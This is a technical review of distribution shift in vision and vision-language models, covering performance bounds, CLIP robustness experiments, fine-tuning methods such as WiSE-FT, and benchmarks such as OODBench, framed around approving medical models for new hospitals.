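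Suppose a model's training data include no X-rays of children, and a hospital wants to use the model only on children. Two worlds could have the same training data and the same children's X-rays, but with every child's diagnosis reversed in the second world. A model that is right 90% of the time in the first world would be right 10% of the time in the second, and the developer could not tell from the available data which world is the real one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. A doctor can easily rule out the reversed world, but does so using medical knowledge that is not in the data.

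Matching a model's internal features across domains doesn't guarantee that it will work on the target either, even if its source error is low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Such a failure could happen if the matching lined up sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other.

Training for robustness can make a model less sensitive to a shift, but the performance guarantee still weakens as the shift grows. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves an error bound that rises in proportion to the size of the shift, and gives an example showing that no proof can improve on this rate in general.

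### A bound for models that answer in words

Oh and colleagues derived a bound for VLMs that answer in free text. They measure performance with mutual information, the amount that an input reveals about an answer:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the input, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in nats; a yes-or-no answer with even odds has an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

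Mutual information isn't directly comparable between settings. Medical questions may have a narrower range of sensible answers than everyday ones, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 nats might reflect the questions rather than the model. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the information in the correct answers to get effective mutual information:

EMI = I(input; model's answer) − I(input; correct answer).

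They then relate EMI to win rate, the share of questions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The theorem assumes an idealized judge that scores each answer by the logarithm of its true probability given the input. The model's average score advantage over the reference then differs from EMI by at most δ + 4.4δ^(1/8), where δ is an upper limit on the average divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the true ones. This bound is loose, at about 2.5 nats when δ = 0.01. In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the rank correlation between EMI and win rate ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 for artificial shifts and from 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones.

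EMI can also miss a total failure. A detector could be always right at one hospital and always wrong at another, where it labels every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick. At both hospitals, its answers carry as much information about the X-rays as the correct diagnoses do, so its EMI is zero at both and the measured loss is zero. The link between EMI and win rate fails here because δ is very large.

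The performance loss in the main theorems is the model's EMI on ID data minus its EMI on OOD data. The simplified theorem states that

loss ≤ Ĥ × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4).

D_image and D_text are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how much the images and the texts have shifted. They range from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Ĥ is the largest value, across all inputs, of the uncertainty in the correct answer plus the uncertainty in the model's answer. Δ, the output mismatch, is an upper limit on how far the model's overall mix of answers differs from the mix of correct answers, added up over the ID and OOD data.

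The simplified theorem assumes that three relationships stay fixed: which images accompany a given text, which texts accompany a given image, and which answers are correct for a given input. These assumptions rule out a shift in the images alone, because if the mix of texts stays the same and each text comes with the same mix of images, the overall mix of images can't change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Oh and colleagues' own test of blurring images while keeping the questions the same.

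The general theorem drops these assumptions and adds a term for each relationship. Two of these terms, also multiplied by Ĥ, cover changes in how images and texts go together. The third is four times the average fourth root of the divergence between the old and new correct answers for the same input. It covers concept shift and, like λ, requires labels from the new setting. Oh and colleagues tested only the simplified formula.

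The experiments used four LLaVA models, an open family of VLMs. The 34 synthetic shifts combined blur or frost on the images with typos or replaced words in the questions, and the 27 natural shifts combined unfamiliar photographs with translations into six languages. The correlation between the estimated loss and the estimated bound was 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the bound accounted for about 56% and 32% of the variation in loss. Both quantities are hard to estimate, and the correlation for natural shifts ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the estimation method. Leaving out Δ, which can't be estimated without the correct answers, weakened the relationship.

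### Why a bound can track losses and still certify nothing

The term 8Δ^(1/4) is large even when the mismatch is small. Suppose 34% of patients at a new hospital have pneumonia and a model reports it in 21%, with no mismatch at the old hospital. Then Δ is about 0.01, and the term is 8 × 0.01^(1/4) ≈ 2.5 nats. For yes-or-no answers, the loss cannot exceed 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 nats, so the bound rules out no possible loss even if the images and texts haven't shifted.

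The term shrinks slowly as the mismatch Δ falls, because it depends on the fourth root of Δ. At Δ = 0.001 the term is still 1.4 nats, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would require a Δ of about 0.00000002.

The proof also contains an error for free-text answers. One step limits the difference in uncertainty between two sets of answers to four times the fourth root of their divergence, and this limit can never exceed about 3.7 nats. But 100 equally likely answers and a single certain answer differ in uncertainty by 4.6 nats. A correct limit would have to include the number of possible answers, which is enormous for free text. The formula may still be a useful index of shift, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee a maximum loss for these models.

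A bound can correlate well with the true losses and still be too loose to justify approval. Suppose the true losses at three hospitals are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a bound gives 51, 52 and 53. The correlation is perfect because it ignores the constant excess of 50 points, but an approver who can tolerate a loss of 5 points can't use the bound to approve the model at any of them. A bound like this is better suited to choosing which hospital to test first. Information theory has also inspired training methods such as *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, which don't need the bound to be tight.

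### Variables the model cannot see

A tester can also try to estimate the loss, rather than bound it, by adjusting the old results. Importance weighting weights each labelled case from the old setting by how many times as common that kind of case is in the new one. If portable X-rays go from 5% of cases to 20%, each one counts four times. A "doubly robust" estimate adds a model that predicts the loss on each input, and it remains correct if either the weights or the predictions are right.

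Both methods fail if an important variable is missing from the data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two ways this happens with text. Some facts, such as who wrote or labelled a text, were never in it. Others are in the text but disappear when a model converts it to numbers. Under their assumptions, the resulting error in the estimate is at most

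ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

A tester can calculate σ, which reflects how poorly the visible variables predict the loss, and ν, which reflects how uneven the weights are. C_Y describes how much the omitted variables would improve the predictions, C_D how much they would change the weights, and ρ how strongly those two effects are correlated. The available data can't determine these three, so the tester has to assume values for them.

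The worst-case error rate depends heavily on the value chosen for the product of the three unknowns. Suppose the adjusted estimate of a model's error rate is 10%, with σ = 0.3 and ν = 1.2. The worst-case error rate is then 13.6% if the product is 0.1 and 28% if it is 0.5. When Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, the most helpful value was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so there is no obvious default. They suggest hiding some known variables and measuring the effect, which gives a reasonable range only if the unknown variables are about as important as the hidden ones.

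They also tested GPT-4.1 on altered versions of competition mathematics problems. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic when the changes were superficial, and more so when they altered the logic of the problem. Several older language models that they used to calculate the weights barely distinguished the original problems from the logically altered ones. A hospital that relied on a similar tool could conclude that its patients match the training data when they don't.

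The inequality should carry over to multimodal models, because the algebra doesn't require X to be text. In radiology, the omitted variables might include the hospital's referral policy or the test it uses to confirm a diagnosis. But the bound still assumes that every relevant combination of variables in the new setting also occurred in the old one. If the new hospital uses a diagnostic rule that no training case followed, the bound doesn't apply.

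The effect sizes may not carry over to multimodal models, since all the experiments used text. Multimodal models may also lose information in a different place. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) found that details of voices and images survive through every layer of the language model, but that the part producing the answer hasn't learned to use them. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) similarly attributes failures more to poor mapping than to poor extraction of visual features. A tester who calculates weights from the internal layers might therefore detect a shift that the model's answers don't reflect. That would help with variables lost inside the model, but not with a referral policy that was never in the input.

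### Guarantees for a stated range of shifts

Narrower guarantees can work in practice. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) adds abstention to robot models to keep violations to at most 5% of executed actions. The median violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% under changes such as a different subset of objects or a different group of tasks. When noise exceeded the calibration range's upper limit of 0.20, the rate rose to 5.4% at 0.21 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating on a slightly wider range than the robot is expected to encounter.

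The range of shifts has to be quite specific. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves that if a tester knows only that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common, no valid procedure can reliably certify every acceptable case, however much data the tester collects. The paper's own method requires the tester to list a finite set of possible shifts in advance.

Even then, a change in the correct answers can undo the guarantee. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a classifier's precision fell to 75.3% when the mix of request types changed. Reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs didn't, the inputs couldn't be used to correct for the change. With 5% of this kind of shift, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3% but cut coverage roughly in half. With 10%, the recalibrated system abstained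 on every request. Runtime detection of unfamiliar inputs also misses this kind of shift, because the inputs look familiar.

### Who can check the assumptions

For a multimodal medical model, the people who could check each assumption often work for different organizations:

| Assumption | What a check requires | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The same input has the same correct answer | Local labels and knowledge of how doctors assign them | The hospital's clinicians |
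| The training data include every relevant kind of case | Details of both the training data and local patients | The developer and the hospital together |
| One model can do well in both settings | Labelled cases from both | The hospital or an outside evaluator, with the developer's data |
| Omitted variables have limited influence | Knowledge of equipment, referrals and record-keeping | Hospital staff, with a statistician |
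| Shifts stay within the stated range | A range fixed before testing, and checks during use | The approver sets it and the hospital monitors it |

If a developer keeps its training data secret, no one else can check the second assumption. An approver could require the developer to disclose the relevant details confidentially, or treat the guarantee as unproven.

The first and third checks both require labelled local cases. Once a hospital has a reasonable number of these, it can measure the model's error rate directly and calculate a confidence interval, which will usually be much narrower than any of these bounds. The interval also depends on future patients resembling those in the sample, but the hospital can check this by labelling new cases from time to time.

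## Training experiments on where robustness comes from

Testing a model at a second hospital can show how much accuracy it loses there, but not what would have prevented the loss. To find out what causes robustness, researchers train models that differ in one respect and give them all the same test. Much of this work concerns CLIP, which in 2021 was far more robust to distribution shift than earlier image classifiers, though its developers couldn't determine why.

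### CLIP's 2021 result and its possible causes

The shifted tests were mostly variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of objects, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles against varied backgrounds, and ImageNet-A collects photographs that one older classifier got wrong.

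Radford and colleagues evaluated models on these five tests and two made from video frames. They found that a standard ImageNet classifier made five times as many mistakes on the seven tests as on ordinary ImageNet images. Zero-shot CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests.

CLIP differed from older classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive training objective.

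Earlier experiments had already ruled out the size of the training set as the source of robustness. Training on a random fraction of the same data lowers a model's accuracy, but the model stays on the same accuracy line, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

Fang and colleagues tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness by recovering the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most shifted tests, the two kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between standard and shifted accuracy, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

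A second experiment removed most of the language from training. A CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr images from YFCC scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. For comparison, the team trained a network on the images alone, then taught it to classify using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, with about the same effective robustness.

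Prompts and the contrastive objective didn't explain the result either. In more than a hundred trials, new prompts raised effective robustness only when they lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet's own images improved robustness little or not at all. The remaining candidate was the training images, and models trained on YFCC were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let a developer collect varied images from the web without paying anyone to label them.

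One weakness of this evidence is that the models were poor classifiers. The best CLIP model trained on the recovered Flickr text alone reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) got more accurate models by reducing the task to 100 classes. Their ordinary classifier, trained on 2.4 million images, was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million.

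Language may also contribute to robustness. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of image styles. More varied styles made both kinds of model more robust, but CLIP remained more robust than the classifiers. Across the experiments, training images matter a great deal, but results conflict on whether captions add anything further.

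### Mixing data sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. No source was best on every shift, so advice to use more varied data is incomplete without details of which data to add.

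Models trained on a mix of two data sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. When the mix was 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection gathered from across the web, the models' accuracy line lay between the lines for the two sources used alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other, and using all 30 million pairs still left it in between. A developer who adds a weaker source to a stronger one may therefore make the model less robust, even if the larger dataset improves overall accuracy.

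Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of a mixture with little compute. When they averaged the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on both. A developer can use this to estimate how a new source would affect robustness before retraining on all the data.

### Removing near-copies and removing a whole style

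If the training images matter most, CLIP may have done well on "shifted" tests because its training data already contained similar pictures. Radford and colleagues searched that data for duplicates of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, training images that are similar to test images, but not duplicates, can also improve accuracy.

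Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used the LAION dataset to investigate the question in their title, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of test sketches with no similar image in the dataset, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. This pattern alone doesn't prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognize and drawn more often.

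The team then removed the similar images from LAION and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image closer than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, many more than the near-duplicates alone. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

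A model trained only on ImageNet, with similar ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP beat that prediction by 36 points, and close matches accounted for only about 5 of them. However, the team noted that deleting dog sketches because the test contained one still left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove an entire style of image from the training data. They distinguish duplicates of test images from domain contamination, where the training data contains the same type of image as a supposedly out-of-distribution test. They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, such as photographs, keep their fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat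 or simplified textures.

Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted a deduplicated version of LAION. Keeping only the images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence gave two collections: LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The team also removed images of the wrong type from the tests, then trained CLIP models from scratch on several sets of equal size:

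| Training set of about 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so it wasn't worse in general. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images stayed around 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random samples, for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. The team expects this ratio to hold at larger scales, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

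The 17.8% accuracy is well above chance, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings. The figure may be slightly inflated, though. About 5% of the held-out LAION images that the classifier labeled natural were not, which suggests that LAION-Natural still contains some renditions or ambiguous pictures.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the two experiments removed different training images. The 2023 experiment removed the images closest to each test image, and CLIP still did well because it could learn from other drawings. The 2024 paper found that at least 11 million renditions had remained after the most thorough pruning in the 2023 experiment. When the 2024 experiment removed almost all renditions, accuracy collapsed. CLIP could recognize a sketch of a dog without having trained on that particular sketch, as long as it had trained on plenty of others.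 The papers interpret CLIP's performance differently. The 2023 paper credited CLIP with learning features that generalize well, while the 2024 paper showed that much of this generalization was limited to styles in its training data.

### How much coverage is enough

The swapped sets in the table also suggest that a model can learn a new style with little loss of accuracy on natural images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Replacing another 3 million raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.3 points. Models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

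The 2024 paper gives two different ranges for the ratio of renditions to natural images that yields the best average accuracy across both styles. The text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Equal shares fall within both ranges. The best ratio for this average may not suit a product whose users mostly submit photographs.

Kempf and colleagues measured how well related styles can substitute for a style missing from the training data. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of their test sketches correctly. Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised this to 30.1% without any examples from the sketch collection. Including sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%. Even a varied mixture failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings, and they attribute this to a lack of features shared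 with the other styles.

Partial coverage can even lower accuracy. When the researchers added sketches of some objects to the training data, accuracy on sketches of other objects was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches. They suspected a shortcut in which the model assumes that any sketch shows one of the objects it has seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A developer could make a similar mistake in medicine by adding portable X-rays only from patients with pneumonia, since the model might learn to treat the portable format as a sign of the disease.

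### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Developers often adapt a general model to one task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of that task. This can undo some of the robustness gained from broad training. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to CLIP using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

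Retraining the whole network did more damage. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared the original CLIP model, a fully fine-tuned copy, and a combination of the two that they call WiSE-FT:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
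| WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning produces a gain of nearly 10 points on ImageNet and a loss of 5 points elsewhere, which a developer looking only at ImageNet would miss. But Crabbé and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models were still significantly more robust than models trained on ImageNet alone.

WiSE-FT averages the numbers, or weights, that define the two networks. If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned model's, the new model uses

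θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights, when a developer has no better information. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than guessing. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between their weights.

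Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can produce a model more accurate than either, because the two make different mistakes. When only the final layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that case, the original model was more confident on the shifted tests and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the model that was more accurate on each.

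Weight averaging also helped where the original model was weak. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on satellite and wildlife images, yet averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively, over ordinary fine-tuning. The averaged model takes no more compute to run. However, averaging requires both sets of weights, so a hospital that buys only the finished product can't apply it. Wortsman and colleagues tested the method only on image classification.

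Small choices during fine-tuning can matter as much as the method. Fine-tuning with two different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step, produced models whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points under distribution shift. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found across random seeds. In both cases, an approver needs to test the exact version for sale on shifted data.

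### Training a VLM to discard irrelevant detail

WiSE-FT repairs a classifier after fine-tuning. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) instead changes the training of VLMs that answer in words. Its authors argue that ordinary training leaves a VLM too sensitive to superficial details, such as an image's brightness or a typo in the question. Their method, Vittle, aims to maximize

I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X),

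where X is the image and question, Y is the desired answer, and Z is the model's internal representation of the input. The first term rewards keeping information about the answer. The second penalizes keeping information about the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so Vittle uses an approximation. It adds a small layer three quarters of the way through the language model. For each piece of the image and text, this layer produces a mean and a variance, draws a random value from the bell curve they define, and blends it with the original representation. Training penalizes these curves for differing from a reference curve, so each detail the model preserves adds to the penalty. One version fixes the reference curve in advance and another learns it.

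The authors tested the method on 30 shifts, mainly with LLaVA-v1.5. On questions about everyday photographs, GPT-4o judged the answers against reference answers. The version with the fixed curve did best on altered inputs:

| Input | Ordinary training | Vittle, fixed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| Altered image | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Altered text | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 |

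When both inputs were altered, the drop from the unaltered score shrank from 15.5 points to 11.7. Nearly half of that reduction came from a lower score on unaltered inputs, and the score on altered inputs rose by 2.1 points. Training took about 20% longer, while answering took almost the same time.

The learned curve did better on unusual real questions, raising the score from 51.6 to 54.6 on one test but only from 60.0 to 60.4 on another. The results also only loosely match the theory. The fixed curve gave the best scores on altered inputs, yet it barely changed the information-based measure of performance loss, from 0.026 to 0.025. Vittle looks like a modest improvement for noisy inputs, but the experiments don't show that it can replace missing training data.

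### What a good score on a shifted test means for approval

ImageNet-Sketch was a severe shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a much smaller one for CLIP, whose training data came from across the internet. Similarly, when a developer tests a medical VLM on images from an outside hospital, the shift can be small if the training data already contains many images from similar scanners and patients.

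The high score is still real, and broad coverage is a good way to obtain one. What it implies for a deployment depends on what the training data covers:

| | Training data covers the deployed inputs | Training data doesn't cover the deployed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data covers the type of input in the test | The score may carry over | The score probably overstates performance |
| Training data doesn't cover the type of input in the test | The score may understate performance | The score is evidence about one unfamiliar type, and others may be harder |

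Radford and colleagues described a case in the top right cell. CLIP was good at reading digitally rendered text, which was common in its training data, but it got only 88% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits. A very simple classifier working directly on the pixels did better. They searched the training data and found almost nothing resembling those digits. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset would make all future inputs effectively in-distribution.

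Collecting test images after a model's training ends guarantees that those exact images are new, but they can still resemble the training data. A sketch drawn yesterday can look much like millions of older ones. Similarly, new X-rays from a familiar type of scanner test whether a model copes with new patients, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a type of scanner it has never encountered. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models, likewise distinguishes contamination, which inflates test scores, from poor coverage, which makes models brittle in use.

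An outside team can't repeat the LAION-Natural experiment on a commercial VLM without its training data and the money to retrain it. But the developer can search the training data, as Radford and colleagues did for MNIST, for images that resemble those in the test and those expected in use, and give an approver the counts by scanner type, patient age and any other factor likely to differ. If the developer won't do this, a high score on a public "shifted" benchmark is weak evidence that the model will work well in a new hospital.

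## Benchmark tests of general-purpose models

Most developers of leading general-purpose VLMs keep their training data secret, but it appears to cover much of the public internet. The older approach of testing on object categories missing from the training data is therefore impractical. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that nobody can list the categories in web-scale data. Testers could collect very rare categories, but these might still not be new to the model, and they may have little to do with real use.

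### Substitutes for unseen categories

One substitute is to corrupt images whose correct answers are known, for example with noise or blur. The tester knows what changed and can compare each image with the original. But a real change of camera or location alters many things at once, and a developer may have trained on the same corruptions. Good results may also not extend to other kinds of shift. In a small test in *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), random noise barely lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, but misleading instructions clearly reduced it.

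Another option is to test models on images from specialist fields that are probably scarce in their training data. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Several exceeded 96% on PACS, a standard test of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, possibly because they had trained on all four styles. On medical and molecular images, the same models often did little better than guessing. GPT-4V scored 46% and Gemini 50% on tissue slides with two possible answers. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features did much better than both, so the images contained usable information that the models failed to connect to the right label. Explaining the field and the categories in the prompt made little difference on average for most models. These results are now mainly of historical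 interest, but the contrast shows why a score on everyday photographs is weak evidence about specialist use.

A tester can also look for atypical examples of common objects. This keeps the test close to everyday use, but testers need a way to judge which examples are atypical, and they often use another model for that.

The last substitute is data created after the model's training ended, which rules out exact copies but not domain contamination. This data also loses its value once a tester publishes the images, because they can then end up in the next model's training data.

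### How OODBench selects its questions

OODBench counts an object in a photograph as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has little to do with the main subject, such as a book in the background of a living room, or if it has an unusual form, such as a skateboard made of cake. Lin and colleagues argue that models learn less about such objects because training captions mostly describe the main subject in its usual form.

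The images come from four public datasets in which people have already labelled the objects: COCO and LVIS, which contain everyday photographs, and nuScenes and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes. CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, score how well each label c fits each image x. Each model flags a pair as an OOD candidate if

S(x, c) < 0.05 or S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0,

where S is the score and c′ is any other label. The first condition picks out low scores, and the second picks out objects that score below some other label. Pairs that both models flag go into the hard set, and pairs that only one flags go into the simple set. People then check a sample.

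The justification comes from information theory. If contrastive training worked perfectly, the score would equal

τ × log[p(x, c) / (p(x)p(c))] + b(x).

The logarithm measures how much more often the image and label occur together than they would by chance. τ is a constant, and b(x) depends only on the image, so neither affects the ranking of labels within one image. This supports using the scores to find weakly associated labels, but not the conclusion that such pairs were rare in another model's training data, which is what OOD is supposed to mean.

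The second condition may also be too broad. Taken literally, it flags every labelled object in an image except the one with the highest score. If a photograph has three labelled objects with different scores, both models will flag at least one object in common, however ordinary it is, and only the human check could keep it out of the hard set.

The finished benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them in the hard set. Each image-object pair produces two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether it does *not*. The benchmark therefore has only about 20,000 pairs, and a standard error that treats the two answers for each pair as independent will usually be too small.

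### Results for the ten models

All ten models were much less accurate on the hard set than on the ID questions. The drop ranged from 22 to 33 percentage points. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, hard set | Recall, ID | Recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 63.5% | 93.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 92.7% | 66.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% |
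| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7% | 66.8% | 93.5% | 57.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7% | 58.5% | 93.3% | 57.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8% | 63.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% |

Recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model answers correctly. In the hard set, this is the share of objects present that the model reports when asked about them. Recall fell by 36 points for Qwen2-VL and 43 for LLaVA-NeXT, while accuracy fell by 24 and 22. Recall may matter more than accuracy to an approver, because a car that misses a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than one that brakes for a shadow.

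The averages combine datasets with very different results. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 points on Cityscapes, 25 on COCO, 33 on nuScenes and more than 52 on LVIS. The drop on nuScenes was about three times the drop on Cityscapes, although both datasets show city streets.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion-parameter version on the hard questions from COCO, nuScenes and Cityscapes, but lost on those from LVIS.

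Lin and colleagues also asked models to count objects and to say which of two kinds was more numerous. GPT-4o's counting accuracy was 48% on ID images and 36% on the hard set. Its counting was already unreliable on ID images, so the shift can't explain most of its errors on the hard set.

Asking the models to work step by step had mixed effects. It raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10 points for Gemini and InternVL2 and 9 for InternVL2.5. Their accuracy on the simple set fell slightly. It did little for Qwen2-VL on any set. GPT-4o's accuracy on in-distribution questions fell from 92% to 78%, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 85% to 65%.

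Even Gemini's improvement is less useful than it looks. Its recall on the hard set stayed at about 65%, so it did not find more of the objects. All of the gain came from questions asking whether the image did *not* contain something.

Those questions are also hard to mark. Lin and colleagues searched each answer for the word "yes" or "no". In one example, they asked GPT-4o whether a photograph of a room did not contain a book, and it replied, "No, the image does not contain a book." The photograph did contain a book, so the correct answer was "no". A keyword search would therefore mark the reply as right even though the model had missed the book. Recall avoids this problem because it depends only on the positively worded questions.

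### Does OODBench measure shift or difficulty?

OODBench selects objects that get low scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, then finds that other models do poorly on them too. That could happen without any distribution shift. A book may get a low score because it is tiny or half hidden, which makes it hard to see however many books were in the training data.

The number of scoring models raises a similar problem. The tested models were most accurate on questions selected by one scorer and less accurate on those selected by two. Adding a third scorer raised accuracy again for most models. Lin and colleagues take the low accuracy with two scorers as a sign that those questions are closest to the models' real OOD data. But accuracy would also be low if two scorers had simply selected harder questions.

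Replacing CLIP, BLIP-2 or both as scorers with other image-text models changed the tested models' accuracy by about 2 points or less, which shows that the results don't depend on those two scorers in particular. However, all of these scorers may have difficulty with small or hidden objects.

OODBench's statistical defence starts with the training data of 50 open models that had disclosed their training sources and had trained on COCO. The paper applied the benchmark's selection rules to COCO's training images, then checked, for each selected pair of image and object, whether any text accompanying the image in a model's training data mentioned the object. The upper confidence limit on the share of pairs with such a mention was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models, but at most 2% for only 27. A further test found that the selected pairs from COCO's training and validation images had very similar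 distributions, and the paper uses this result to extend its conclusion to the benchmark.

This supports the idea that captions often ignore background objects. It is weak evidence of distribution shift, though, because a pair can count as OOD even if the model trained on that photograph. The model may also have learned what books look like from thousands of other images whose captions mention them. And since all 50 models trained on COCO, its validation photographs are about as close to in-distribution as new images can be. A comparison with the ID pairs would help, because a rate below 5% doesn't distinguish the two sets if captions rarely mention the objects in ID pairs either.

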